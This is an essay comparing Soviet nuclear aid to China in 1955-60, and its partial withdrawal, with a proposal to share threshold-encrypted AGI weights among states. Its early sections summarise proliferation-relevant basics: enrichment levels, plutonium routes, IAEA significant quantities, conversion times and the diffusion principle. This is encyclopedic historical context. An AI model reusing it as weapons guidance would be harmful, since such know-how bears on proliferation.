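# Irreversible Transfers of Nuclear Know-How and the Decision to Decrypt Shared AI Weights

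## What it means for a transfer to be irreversible

A transfer is irreversible if the supplier cannot later undo it. Governments have made many such transfers of nuclear technology since the 1950s, and they may make them in artificial intelligence too. In the AI case, several states share an advanced model, and each holds an encrypted copy that none can decrypt alone. Some members then ask for a readable copy of their own, and the rest have to decide whether to help decrypt it. If they refuse, they can still agree a year later, but once they have helped, they have no sure way to undo it.

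*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, describes an arrangement of this kind. It proposes a joint project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to the supply of advanced chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would encrypt the model and give each founder a part, and decryption would need the consent of two-thirds of the founders, which is six if there are nine. The aim is to stop the United States, which would host half the computing power, from taking the finished system for itself.

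A separate rule requires the approval of two-thirds of the founders, as well as two-thirds of the votes, to release the model. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could block a release but not force one. Countries outside the project that agree not to train rival models would get restricted access to models running on the project's computers, but no copy. The note proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible", and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

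### Weights, keys and copies

The founders would be guarding the model's weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the mathematical parameters with which a model turns inputs into outputs. These numbers are learned in training and stored in a file. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the file costs almost nothing. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

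Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. Threshold decryption divides that key among several holders and sets a minimum number who must cooperate to decrypt the file. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes a version in which anyone can encrypt a file with a public key. To decrypt it, each participant uses its own key share to compute a partial result that is useless by itself. Combining enough of these results restores the original file. *Truth, Justice, and Secrecy* (2025) explains that, with the standard way of splitting a secret, fewer shares than the threshold reveal nothing about it. This protection ends once a recipient has the readable weights, because withholding key shares can no longer prevent access.

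A state can also use a model without holding its weights. Under hosted access, users send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. The host can monitor use, repair a fault for everybody at once, or switch the service off. These powers disappear when the weights are downloadable. Bengio and colleagues note that users can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, and that its developer cannot make anyone install a fix. Websites that distribute models can take one down, which hinders casual users, but anyone who has stored a copy keeps it.

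Those findings concern weights released publicly. If a copy is decrypted for only one government, the supplier is somewhat better off, because it knows who has the copy and can ask for its deletion. But it would then have to take the recipient's word that no copies remain, or inspect every machine that might hold one.

A state might want its own copy of a model even if hosted access gives it the same answers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for sharing a jointly built model, mentions efficiency and faster responses when the model runs in several countries. It suggests transferring the weights to a licensed company or agency in each state, which could adapt the model for local uses and sell access at home. Holding the weights also lets a user keep sensitive data off foreign servers. The supplier's power to switch off a hosted model reassures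 the supplier but worries the recipient, and that power ends once the model runs on the recipient's own machines.

### Two routes to a bomb

Nuclear suppliers have lived with the same conflict for seventy years. Following what happened to them takes a little physics.

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) lists the difficulty of getting enough of this material among the greatest barriers to nuclear proliferation and terrorism. Much of what suppliers have tried to control, and later recover, is therefore the material or the means of making it.

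The uranium route depends on enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20%, and weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90%. Reaching 20% already takes about 90% of the effort needed to produce weapons-grade material, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

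Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors make it when uranium-238 in the fuel captures a neutron and decays in two steps into plutonium-239. The plutonium cannot be used in a weapon while it is mixed with the leftover uranium and intensely radioactive waste in the used fuel. *Fissile Material Basics*, from the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, describes the second facility this route needs, a reprocessing plant, which separates the plutonium chemically.

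Heavy water lets a state make plutonium without enriching uranium. It is water in which deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, replaces ordinary hydrogen. A reactor needs a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons so that the chain reaction continues, and heavy water absorbs so few neutrons that the reactor can run on natural uranium. Graphite can do the same job. Carnegie Endowment's *A Plutonium Primer* (2004) lists a reactor moderated by heavy water or graphite, a plant to produce the moderator, and a reprocessing plant among the facilities for making plutonium.

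A research reactor, built for experiments, training and making isotopes, can contribute to both routes. Highly enriched fresh fuel is already weapon material. If the fuel is enriched below 20%, the plutonium that forms inside it is the larger worry. Staff also learn to run a reactor and handle its fuel. The American programme Atoms for Peace, announced in 1953, began the spread of these reactors. *Nuclear Terrorism Potential* recounts how the United States, the Soviet Union, France and others then supplied many countries with research reactors and weapon-usable uranium.

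How quickly a state could turn such material into a bomb depends on the material's form. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, the amounts from which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. These figures allow for losses in manufacture. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER) estimates that a typical weapon contains 3 to 5 kg of plutonium. The IAEA also estimates how long it would take to convert the material into finished metal parts.

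| Starting material | Time to finished metal parts |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 3–12 months |

The estimates assume that every necessary plant exists, that the state has tested its processes and that the rest of the bomb is ready. A country without those things would need far longer.

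Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that states keep their promises about nuclear material. A comprehensive agreement covers all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, while an item-specific agreement covers only what it lists, perhaps one reactor and its fuel. Under either agreement, inspectors detect diversion, and the risk of early detection may deter it. But inspectors have no power to stop a government that has decided to divert material.

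### Four kinds of transfer

A nuclear export usually combines four kinds of thing: continuing services and supplies, materials, equipment and plants, and knowledge. A country that buys a research reactor, for example, gets a promise of future fuel, a first load of fuel, a building full of equipment and a group of trained staff. Whether the supplier can take the export back depends on which kind is in question. American law shows the differences well because its drafters had to decide what to demand of each.

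A supplier that changes its mind can stop providing continuing services and supplies, such as fuel deliveries, spare parts, repairs and the work of visiting engineers. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for the US Congress, explain that an American cooperation agreement permits trade without guaranteeing it, and that each export needs its own licence or other authorisation. The law also requires the United States to end nuclear exports to a state without recognised nuclear weapons if the president finds that it has exploded a nuclear device or materially violated its safeguards agreement, though the president can waive the ban. A cutoff takes effect at once but stops only future supplies and services. The recipient may have a stockpile, find another seller or learn to make what it needs itself. Hosted access to an AI model is also a continuing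 service.

A supplier of nuclear materials can try to get back what it has delivered, and fuel that has left the recipient's country can no longer be diverted there. Title 42 of the U.S. Code requires most American nuclear cooperation agreements to include a right to demand the return of nuclear materials and equipment, along with any plutonium or enriched uranium produced with them. The supplier can invoke this right only if the recipient explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement, so regretting the sale is not enough. Return also requires the recipient's cooperation, which a government that has just tested a bomb may refuse. Short of return, the United States keeps a veto over reprocessing or enriching what it supplied.

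Equipment and plants fall under the same return clause, but a reactor that has run for years is radioactive and stands on someone else's land, so the supplier can't easily take it back. In practice, the supplier withholds fuel and parts instead. Withholding fuel gives the supplier less leverage over a reactor that burns natural uranium than over one that needs enriched fuel. The supplier can also insist on continued inspection. The U.S. Code requires a guarantee that safeguards will last as long as the equipment or material stays under the recipient's control, even if the agreement has ended.

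Knowledge is held in documents and in trained people, and some of it is tacit, learned by practice and hard to write down. A supplier can stop teaching, call its experts home and ask for the manuals back, but the recipient may have kept copies, and the supplier cannot make engineers forget how to run a reactor.

The American rules reflect this. A separate permit system, known as Part 810, covers most transfers of reactor designs, operating information and training, and Kerr and Nikitin point out that these transfers do not need a cooperation agreement. The return clause covers materials and equipment but not technology. Under another clause, if a recipient uses sensitive technology to build a plant or make plutonium, the guarantees that cover American exports also apply to that plant or plutonium. These guarantees depend on the recipient continuing to keep its promise about how it will use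 the knowledge.

Decrypted weights are hard to classify under this scheme. They are a definite object, like a fuel rod, so a supplier can identify exactly what it handed over. But a recipient can return the file and keep a copy, so for purposes of recall, weights should be classed with knowledge.

### Three claims about irreversibility

Arguments about irreversible transfers tend to run together three claims that need different evidence:

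1. Recall: the supplier cannot get back what it transferred.
2. Independence: the recipient can now act without the supplier.
3. Intent: the recipient will act against the supplier's wishes.

An irreversible transfer does not necessarily make the recipient independent. A country may have a hundred well-trained nuclear engineers, whose training nobody can take back, and still have no reactor, no fuel and no way to separate plutonium. Similarly, a state with decrypted weights but few suitable chips can barely run the model. Independence also depends on what else the recipient needs and who controls it.

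A recipient can also become independent of its supplier while the transferred material can still be returned. Fresh research-reactor fuel made of highly enriched uranium is among the easiest things to ship home, but the IAEA estimates that a state with everything else it needs could turn the fuel into weapon parts within weeks. A supplier that exercises its right of return a month late may be too late to prevent this.

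Intent is separate from capability, as Japan's case shows. In 1988 the United States gave Japan thirty years' advance consent to send used fuel to Europe for reprocessing and to bring the separated plutonium home by sea. Japan has held separated plutonium for decades and has built no weapon, so outsiders could infer rather little about its governments' intent from its capability. But intent can change after delivery, with a new government or a new threat, so a supplier making a transfer that can't be reversed needs it to be safe with later governments too.

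A cutoff also may not move a recipient's independence and intent in the same direction. Shen and Xia (2012) conclude in *Between Aid and Restriction* that the Soviet Union's withdrawal of nuclear help from China in 1959–60 may have slowed the Chinese programme considerably, but that it did not weaken Mao Zedong's determination to have the bomb and may have strengthened it.

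## What the Soviet Union gave China, 1955 to 1959

Mao Zedong wanted an atomic bomb before the Soviet Union had agreed to help him with even a research reactor. In 1949 Stalin refused to let a visiting Chinese delegation see Soviet nuclear sites and showed it a documentary film instead. When Mao visited a few months later, he watched a film of the first Soviet atomic test. Shen (2003), in *蘇聯對中國研製核武器的幫助與制約*, quotes him telling a bodyguard that the Americans and the Soviets had the bomb, so China could make a few too.

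In Beijing in October 1954, Mao asked Nikita Khrushchev for the secret of the bomb and for help in producing it. Roland Timerbaev, a retired Russian ambassador, recounts the conversation in *Yaderny Kontrol Digest* (1998), the journal of PIR Center, a Moscow research institute. Khrushchev answered that if Moscow armed China, Washington would arm West Germany, and that Soviet bombs already protected China. Moscow also used to argue that China was too poor and technically too weak for a weapons programme, according to *The Soviet Union's understanding and reaction to China's development of atomic bombs* (Cui and Wang, 2025). Khrushchev offered a small research reactor instead.

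On 15 January 1955 the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party approved a bomb programme. Mao told them that China would succeed with Soviet help and could succeed without it. Two days later the Soviet Union announced civil nuclear aid for China and several East European countries. China had therefore decided to build a bomb before any of this aid arrived.

### Six agreements

Between 1955 and 1958 the two governments signed six nuclear agreements, which PIR Center lists from Chinese sources.

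| Date | What the Soviet Union undertook to do |
|---|---|
| 20 January 1955 | Prospect for uranium jointly with China and buy the surplus |
| 27 April 1955 | Supply a research reactor and a cyclotron |
| 17 August 1956 | Help China build a nuclear industry |
| 19 December 1956 | Leave the prospecting to Chinese control but keep assisting it |
| 15 October 1957 | Supply a model of an atomic bomb, a missile and the documents for them |
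| 29 September 1958 | Keep to a schedule of deliveries and amounts of aid |

The cooperation began with uranium because both sides wanted it. The Soviet Union was short of ore, and China had promising deposits but few people who could assess them. Moscow sent geologists and supplied the mining equipment. Under the 1956 revision, which Moscow proposed, the Soviet Union withdrew its investment but its experts stayed. China took over the mines and so controlled its own ore before its first reactor was running.

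The April 1955 agreement was formally civilian. It promised a heavy-water reactor of 6,500 to 10,000 kilowatts, fuel for it, training for physicists, and a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates charged particles for experiments. The agreement of August 1956 added laboratories and industrial plants. Shen and Xia report that the documents Moscow handed over in these years never mentioned nuclear weapons. But Ivan Arkhipov, who led the Soviet specialists in China, recalled in his memoirs that the Chinese repeatedly told Moscow their main purpose was to learn how to extract material for a bomb. Moscow did not respond and continued building the reactor.

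Under the accord of 15 October 1957, Soviet nuclear aid to China was no longer presented as civilian. The Soviet Union promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, and industrial equipment for enriching uranium. It also promised sample missiles by the end of 1961, the design of a test site, and training for the people who would carry out the test. Mikhail Pervukhin, the Soviet official in charge of foreign aid, told the Chinese negotiators that Moscow had never offered anyone such an agreement.

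Uranium hexafluoride, one item on the list, becomes a gas when gently heated. A diffusion plant pumps the gas through porous barriers, and the lighter molecules, which contain uranium-235, pass through slightly more often. The two kinds of molecule have masses of 349 and 352 units, and the speed of a gas molecule varies with the inverse square root of its mass, so the lighter ones move only √(352/349), or about 1.004, times as fast. A single barrier barely changes the mixture, so the plant has to repeat the step thousands of times to reach weapons grade, and it works only if the barriers are good. Moscow promised enough hexafluoride to start the Chinese plant.

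The agreement of September 1958 filled in the details project by project and set 1959 or 1960 as the completion date.

### Why Khrushchev agreed

Khrushchev refused to give China the bomb in 1954 but promised it in 1957. Shen and Xia explain both decisions by his political position at home. After Stalin's death he was fighting for the Soviet leadership and wanted Mao's backing, so in 1954 he offered civil nuclear help as a compromise. In June 1957 Georgy Malenkov, Lazar Kaganovich and Vyacheslav Molotov tried to remove him. He defeated them, and on 5 July he sent his colleague Anastas Mikoyan to China to find out whether Mao supported him, which Mao did.

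The timing fits this explanation well. When China asked for help with missiles in August 1956, Moscow offered little more than teachers, teaching materials and places for 50 students. In March 1957, after China had helped it through the crises in Poland and Hungary, Moscow offered more, but not enough to satisfy the Chinese. In June 1957 Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the Chinese weapons programme, asked Arkhipov for help with atomic bombs and missiles, and Arkhipov said he would have to wait for instructions. On 22 July, less than three weeks after Mikoyan's trip, Arkhipov told Nie that Moscow was willing to help.

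The historian Victor Gobarev gave a different account in 1999, which Shen and Xia summarise in order to dispute it. He saw Khrushchev as the last romantic believer in world socialist revolution, who regarded China as his most important ally, armed it for that reason, and realised only gradually that Mao might one day turn the weapons on the Soviet Union. This would explain why the 1957 offer was so generous, but not why it came in 1957, because Khrushchev presumably also believed in world revolution in 1954 and 1956, when he gave much less. Cui and Wang also find that the Soviet view of a Chinese bomb did not change in 1957, even though the aid did, which fits a political bargain better than a change of mind.

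Still, Shen and Xia infer a motive from a sequence of events. They write that they "strongly believe" Khrushchev was repaying Mao, but they cite no document in which he says so. Their explanation is also weaker for the civil aid than for the bomb, because a reactor for China had influential supporters whether or not Khrushchev needed Mao. Ichikawa (2019), in *Reconsidering “Eternal Brotherhood”*, describes two letters in which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, and the ministers above him urged the leadership to export nuclear technology to China. The first dates from April 1954, half a year before Khrushchev's visit to Beijing, and went to Malenkov, then premier and Khrushchev's rival. Its signatories wanted to counter American nuclear aid to Western Europe. The second letter mentions the uranium deposits in China, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Ichikawa adds that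 Soviet scientists, cut off from the West for years, were eager to meet Chinese colleagues who had trained there.

Domestic politics remains the best available explanation for Soviet help with the bomb itself. On Shen and Xia's account, Khrushchev's position was secure by 1958, so his reason for helping had lasted about a year. That should worry anyone deciding on an irreversible transfer.

### The reactor and the plants

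The reactor and cyclotron were built at Tuoli, southwest of Beijing. Chinese scientists practised on the 7,000-kilowatt reactor and, with Soviet help, obtained a small amount of plutonium from it. But it was a slow source of bomb material. In his first letter, Kurchatov estimated that the slightly smaller reactor he had in mind would produce no more than 5 grams of plutonium a day. At that rate, it would take more than four years of uninterrupted running to make 8 kg, the amount around which the IAEA now plans its inspections, and China would still have needed a reprocessing plant.

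The Soviet Union handed over the reactor on 27 September 1958. Shen and Xia give the year as 1957, but this looks like a slip, because their footnote cites a newspaper of 28 September 1958 and two pages earlier they say the reactor and cyclotron were finished in June 1958. Ichikawa, using the official Chinese history, reports that the reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 13 June 1958 and that the ceremony followed on 27 September. *Chinese Bomb*, a newspaper report from July 1960, also dates the start-up of both machines to September 1958.

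Moscow had promised China the initial designs for the reactor and the cyclotron. According to *China's Nuclear Programme*, which draws on the historians Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng, Soviet engineers supervised the construction and debugged the equipment but never handed over the designs. Without them, a country can run its reactor but will find it harder to build another.

The enrichment plant at Lanzhou, in the northwest, mattered more for the bomb. The official Chinese history, as Ichikawa quotes it, describes the plant as basically complete when Soviet support stopped. The plutonium route was far behind. Workers had dug the foundations of the production reactor and poured concrete, but nobody had yet decided to go ahead with the reprocessing plant. Ichikawa thinks this partly explains why China built a uranium bomb first.

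Sources disagree about how much enrichment technology came with the plant. Evgeny Negin, a Soviet bomb designer, and Yuri Smirnov, a physicist, wrote in the 1990s that Moscow sent gas-diffusion machines and an electromagnetic separator with 250 tons of magnets, which it had dismantled at its own atomic energy institute. The official Chinese history does not mention these deliveries, but Ichikawa points out that one of its photographs shows a machine very similar to the Soviet diffusion apparatus. Liu and Liu list the diffusion plant and its barriers among the advanced technology that Moscow did not transfer. Both accounts could be true if China received working machines but not the know-how to make the barriers inside them. China could then have run the plant only for as long as the parts lasted.

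Soviet engineers also helped build the weapons laboratory at Haiyan. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018) describes it as a replica of Arzamas-16, the closed city where the Soviet Union designed its own bombs.

### Missiles

China would also need a way to deliver a bomb. On 20 December 1957 two trains brought 60 railway cars of R-2 missiles and related equipment to the Chinese border. The Wilson Center's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends* counts only two missiles, shipped in January 1958, so most of the freight may have been launching and support equipment. The Soviet army had already retired the R-2, an improved version of the German V-2 rocket of the Second World War. Qian Xuesen, the American-trained engineer who led China's missile research, told the troops that the missile was out of date but would serve as a teaching tool and spare them wasted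 effort.

A Soviet team of 103 specialists came to teach Chinese soldiers to operate the missile. They trained the soldiers one to one for three months, and then the Chinese took over the teaching. By late July 1958, 1,357 soldiers could handle the missile. Surface-to-air missiles followed that November with another 95 specialists, and in October 1959 a Chinese battalion used one to shoot down a Taiwanese reconnaissance plane over Beijing.

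Some Chinese officials wanted finished weapons more than training in how to make them. In transcripts of defence talks from autumn 1957, translated by the Wilson Center, the two sides discuss the quality of Soviet blueprints, the training of technicians and who would pay. Wang Yi, of the Chinese general staff, told the Soviet side that the best alternative would be a guided missile able to carry an atomic bomb. A finished missile would have armed China sooner, but the Chinese army would have learned much less about how to build another.

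### Training, and two sets of doubtful numbers

The largest training effort outside China was at Dubna, near Moscow, where eleven socialist countries founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in March 1956. The Soviet Union paid half the costs and China a fifth. The institute had the world's largest synchrocyclotron, a more powerful relative of the cyclotron, and its rules gave every member state the institute's research results. Wang Ganchang, one of China's leading nuclear physicists, worked there from 1956 to 1960 and became its vice-director. He recalled that when the Chinese did not know something, the Soviet scientists told them. Because China had helped pay for this research and taken part in it, Moscow had even less claim to it than to what Soviet experts taught in Beijing.

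The main teacher in Beijing was Evgeny Vorobyev, a close colleague of Kurchatov. He arrived in May 1957 with about a dozen specialists and stayed until November 1959. His team wrote courses on enriched uranium and plutonium and supervised experiments on the new reactor.

Shen and Xia write that the Institute of Physics had about 60 nuclear physicists when Vorobyev came and 6,000 when he left. The second figure can hardly mean physicists and probably counts all the institute's staff. In January 1955 Premier Zhou Enlai said that China needed at least 300 to 500 nuclear specialists, did not have them, and would need four or five years to train them. In April 1956 the party ordered a transfer of people into the whole nuclear effort. The order, which Shen and Xia print in their appendix, called for 2,462 university graduates, 760 graduates of technical schools, 1,895 officials (819 of them technical)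 and 5,055 workers. Even if all the university graduates and technical officials had been physicists and had gone to this one institute, they would have numbered about 3,300. Growth to 6,000 staff is still remarkable, but it is weak evidence of how many people could design a bomb.

The number of Soviet experts is uncertain too:

- Yuan Chenglong, a former vice-minister of the Chinese nuclear ministry, recalled more than 1,000 working there.
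- Russian sources give 640 for the nuclear programme.
- Liu and Liu count 233 who worked on the design and early construction of nuclear plants between July 1955 and the end of 1959.
- Soviet records for 1958 alone show 111 experts from the main nuclear administration and 43 geologists.

The figure of 233 covers only part of the work, so it does not contradict the others. The first two are both given as totals, and it is unclear from the record which is right. Yuan was recalling events decades later, and people who came for a short visit or returned for a second tour could account for some of the gap.

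### The lectures of 1958

In June 1958 a group of weapon designers from Arzamas-16 came to Beijing to explain the bomb. Nikolai Pavlov, a senior official of the Soviet atomic ministry, had told the specialists bound for China that the Chinese wanted to produce an atomic bomb "and we should tell them how to do it". The group left on 2 August.

Shen and Xia describe how the lecturers divided the subject. Victor Gavrilov covered the general physics of the bomb, with special attention to the blast wave and to critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Negin explained the design of the explosive charge and the principles behind it. Nikolai Maslov drew the charge inside its casing and explained what each of the automatic devices around it was for and how it worked.

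Negin also recalled that he and his colleagues travelled around China, inspected factories and worked out how Chinese enterprises could cooperate on a bomb. They told their hosts what the country lacked and what to do first. This advice came from people who had already built a weapon and knew where the work tends to go wrong, which a blueprint does not show. It was useful to China even though the promised model never arrived.

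### What Moscow kept back

Khrushchev claimed in his memoirs, as quoted by PIR Center, that "we were giving China everything" and that the Soviet Union had no secrets from it. He had said much the same to a visiting Japanese politician in October 1964, shortly before China's first nuclear test.

Moscow told each lecturer to discuss only the part of the 1951 bomb design he had been responsible for. Soviet leaders rejected a proposal to share a more advanced device, although the Soviet arsenal had advanced in the seven years since that design. The lecturers believed that the Chinese got everything they wanted, but only within these limits and those of the lecturers' own knowledge.

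Other experts worked under vaguer rules. According to a 1957 report to the Soviet leadership, nobody had told several advisers what they could disclose. Fearing punishment, they did little or repeated what the Chinese already knew from the newspapers. Vorobyev had to avoid his colleagues' questions about nuclear submarines, a technology Moscow had refused to share in the 1957 negotiations. By the autumn of 1959 the instructions were stricter. Major General Aleksandr Savel'ev went to China to teach missile operation, with orders to lecture only on equipment already delivered. When he asked Moscow whether he could go further, the head of the Soviet missile forces told him not to answer Chinese questions at all.

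Khrushchev's memoirs undercut his claim to have had no secrets. In the same passage, he declines to say what the model bomb was because that is a state secret, and then explains why he decided not to send it. Nie, by contrast, thought Moscow wanted China to copy third-line or outdated equipment and stay well behind. The official Chinese history also stresses how inadequate the help was, though Ichikawa thinks that history undervalues what arrived. Each side had a reason to tell the story its own way, because Khrushchev could present himself as a generous ally whom China had wronged, and Beijing could present the bomb as its own achievement.

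The evidence suggests that Moscow taught China how an early atomic bomb worked and supplied much of the industry needed to build one. It held back newer designs and, if Liu and Liu are right, enrichment barrier technology. Restricting the lectures to the 1951 design protected the Soviet lead over China but did much less to keep China from getting a bomb, because that design worked.

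## The Soviet withdrawal of 1959–60 and the Chinese bomb

When the Soviet weapon designers left Beijing in August 1958, China was still waiting for the model bomb and blueprints that the Soviet Union had promised in the 1957 accord. Khrushchev had apparently meant to send them, as he wrote to Premier Zhou Enlai on 24 April 1958 that a Soviet government commission would handle the delivery quickly. In June 1959 he cancelled the delivery, and by late August 1960 he had withdrawn every Soviet specialist from the Chinese nuclear industry. Four years later China tested a bomb made with uranium from a plant that Soviet engineers had left unfinished.

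### The quarrel of 1958

In the summer of 1958, China and the Soviet Union were already arguing about a joint radio station and a joint submarine fleet. Then the Chinese army shelled Jinmen, an island under Taiwan's control. According to Shen and Xia, China did not consult Moscow, although other countries would hold the Soviet Union responsible for its ally's actions. Khrushchev twice promised in public to protect China with Soviet nuclear weapons, but he complained to Mao in person that he had no idea what China would do the next day.

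A dispute over an American missile made matters worse. In air battles over Wenzhou, on the Chinese coast, Taiwanese pilots fired several Sidewinders, new heat-seeking air-to-air missiles, and one landed without exploding. Soviet advisers reported the find, and Moscow asked to examine it. The Chinese did not answer at first, then said they were still studying it. Khrushchev withdrew an offer of technical material on the R-12, a Soviet intermediate-range missile. Some months later the Chinese handed over the Sidewinder, badly reassembled and without its heat sensor, which Soviet officials thought the Chinese had lost or kept. Shen and Xia take this story from Khrushchev's memoirs, which give the Soviet side of the dispute.

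According to Khrushchev's son Sergei, Khrushchev then consulted Efim Slavsky, the Soviet atomic minister. He decided to let China have a sample R-12 missile after all, but to reconsider supplying the bomb. Unless relations improved, he wanted China to master atomic technology "the later the better".

Soviet officials began to find reasons for delay. They asked China to build a special storeroom for the model, rejected the finished room as insecure, and accepted it only after the Chinese had tightened security. According to the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), an American translation of parts of the official Chinese history, Moscow had named November 1958 as the delivery date. To be ready in time, the staff of the new weapons institute in Beijing helped build its offices and storerooms in less than three months.

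Soviet staff loaded the model and its documents into two or three sealed railcars. Guards watched the cars day and night for about half a year, but nobody ordered the cars to leave. In 1959 Aleksandr Churin, Slavsky's first deputy, telephoned the party's Central Committee to ask for a decision. Khrushchev called a special meeting, where he decided not to send the model.

### The letter of 20 June 1959

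The Soviet leadership put the decision in writing on 20 June, and a Soviet diplomat handed the text to Zhou on 26 June. *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959) gives the Geneva negotiations on a nuclear test ban treaty as the reason. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had agreed on most of the treaty's articles, and a summit was about to begin. If Western governments learned that Moscow was giving China a sample bomb, they might wreck the talks. If the three powers signed a ban, a later Chinese test would give the West grounds for abandoning it. Soviet weapons would meanwhile protect the whole socialist camp.

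The CPSU Central Committee proposed that Soviet experts concentrate on building up China's nuclear industry, including the production of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium for a bomb), rather than announcing an end to nuclear aid. The experts thought China would need at least two years to produce any, and the committee argued that China would have no use for the weapon data before then. By that time, Soviet leaders would know more about Western intentions, and the two parties could decide what to do.

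So Moscow was withholding the less important half of its help. The blueprints it held back were for a bomb that Soviet designers had already explained in Beijing, and it still offered to help China make fissile material, which was harder to obtain.

The test ban was probably not Khrushchev's only reason, though it was the one reason Moscow could give without accusing Mao of anything. Arkhipov, the head of the Soviet specialists, recalled that Moscow had asked Beijing in 1958 to support a ban and had received no answer. When Moscow asked in 1959 about the spread of nuclear weapons, Beijing replied curtly that it expected the equipment for making the "final products". The Russian diplomat Roland Timerbaev thought Khrushchev feared that China would drag him into a war with the United States. Shen and Xia put most weight on the Taiwan crisis, and add that Khrushchev no longer needed Mao's backing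 at home. These explanations can't be told apart by timing, because the Taiwan crisis and the groundwork for the Geneva talks both fell in 1958, the year the delays began.

It is also unclear how final Khrushchev meant the decision to be. The Nuclear Museum quotes him as ruling in May 1959 that the Soviet Union should under no circumstances keep transferring atomic secrets to China. Shen and Xia think he meant the suspension as a warning. In February 1959 Moscow sold China plans and manufacturing rights for warships and naval missiles, and in September Khrushchev approved sending six more defence specialists for a year or two. Soviet engineers also stayed at the nuclear plants for another year, which fits a warning better than a final break.

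### Fourteen months' notice

In July 1959, without waiting for the two years to pass, Zhou told Song Renqiong, the minister in charge of the nuclear programme, that China would build the bomb on its own and planned to spend eight years on it. Song's ministry aimed to achieve a breakthrough in three years, master the technology in five and have a stock of bombs in eight. Zhou told the ministry to cut back less urgent work.

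In late 1959, while Soviet specialists were still in China, the ministry asked for faster construction at the Lanzhou enrichment plant so that it could learn as much as possible before they left (Zhang 2017, *China’s Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*). Workers finished the main building on 18 December, but the Soviet specialists objected that it was too dirty for the machines and would need more than another month of work. The plant's managers had more than 1,400 people scrub it for 24 hours. Chinese crews installed the first machines on 27 December, six months after the letter. The official history presents this as a triumph of Mao Zedong Thought, so its account of the 24-hour cleaning may be exaggerated.

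Soviet help became harder to get after Soviet and Chinese leaders quarrelled in October 1959. By February 1960 the Chinese embassy was reporting that Moscow met requests about nuclear weapons with indifference, delay or refusal. The suspicion was mutual, and a report to the KGB, the Soviet security service, complained that Chinese scientists had pressed a visiting Soviet academician on secret subjects while withholding basic facts about their own laboratories. In March 1960 the Soviet party leadership approved stricter secrecy rules for specialists working abroad. In June, according to Zhang, Moscow refused to provide the technology for making uranium hexafluoride, the gas that Lanzhou would enrich.

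The recall began that same month at the Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing, where the Soviets also stopped supplying research equipment. On 6 July eight specialists at the institute that designed nuclear plants received orders to go home early. Five who were installing equipment at Lanzhou left on 8 July, and the last Soviet experts there left on 3 August. By 23 August no Soviet experts remained in the Chinese nuclear industry.

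China had almost fourteen months' notice, counting from the day Zhou received the letter. If Khrushchev had recalled everyone in June 1959, Lanzhou would have had an unfinished hall with no machines installed.

### What the experts took and what they left

The departing experts took important blueprints and other materials with them. At Lanzhou, they carried some of the technical data back to the Soviet Union, and some was burned. The China Project's *The story of China’s first atomic bomb* describes Chinese teams piecing shredded Soviet documents back together. But according to Song's memoirs, some experts gave important papers to their Chinese colleagues before leaving. Moscow had to rely on the specialists to bring the documents back, and some didn't want to.

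Shen and Xia's figures for the damage come partly from a letter by Li Yingxiang, an editor of the official history. The Soviet Union had promised to help build 30 nuclear projects. By September 1960 nine were complete. Nine others shut down entirely because Soviet equipment and materials no longer came, and the remaining 12 were neither finished nor abandoned. Sixteen projects had complete or nearly complete designs, but only 13 had all or nearly all of their equipment. Chinese engineers often had to restart projects from the beginning because they had not yet mastered the key technology.

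These totals give a minor plant the same weight as Lanzhou, which mattered most for the bomb and was still unfinished. Its building and most of its main machines were in place, but some important components had never arrived. China also kept its uranium mines, its research reactor and the people who had learned from the Soviet specialists. According to the official history, 595 key staff at Lanzhou had a preliminary understanding of the process. Shen and Xia also count about 260 Chinese who had trained in nuclear engineering and design in the two countries.

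One Soviet restriction turned out to help China. Moscow would not accept Chinese trainees at its own enrichment plants, so in September 1958 China began building a small enrichment laboratory in Beijing, and Soviet experts came there to teach. After Moscow recalled its experts, China kept the laboratory and tested procedures there before trying them at Lanzhou. If the trainees had gone to a Soviet plant, Moscow could have sent them home in 1960 and China would have had nowhere to practise.

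### Starting Lanzhou without its designers

Morale at Lanzhou was low after 3 August. Some employees said they could finish the building but could never run the plant, and some thought of going home to farm. China was in a famine, and the government gave the plant's workers priority for food.

In January 1961 a deputy minister, Yuan Chenglong, moved to the Lanzhou site and organised more than 20 teams to inspect it. They found 1,395 problems but concluded that the Soviet design was sound, the main structure was well built and the main equipment was complete. The ministry could therefore keep the plant and concentrate on repairs and missing parts. It made Lanzhou its first priority and suspended work on the plutonium-production reactor.

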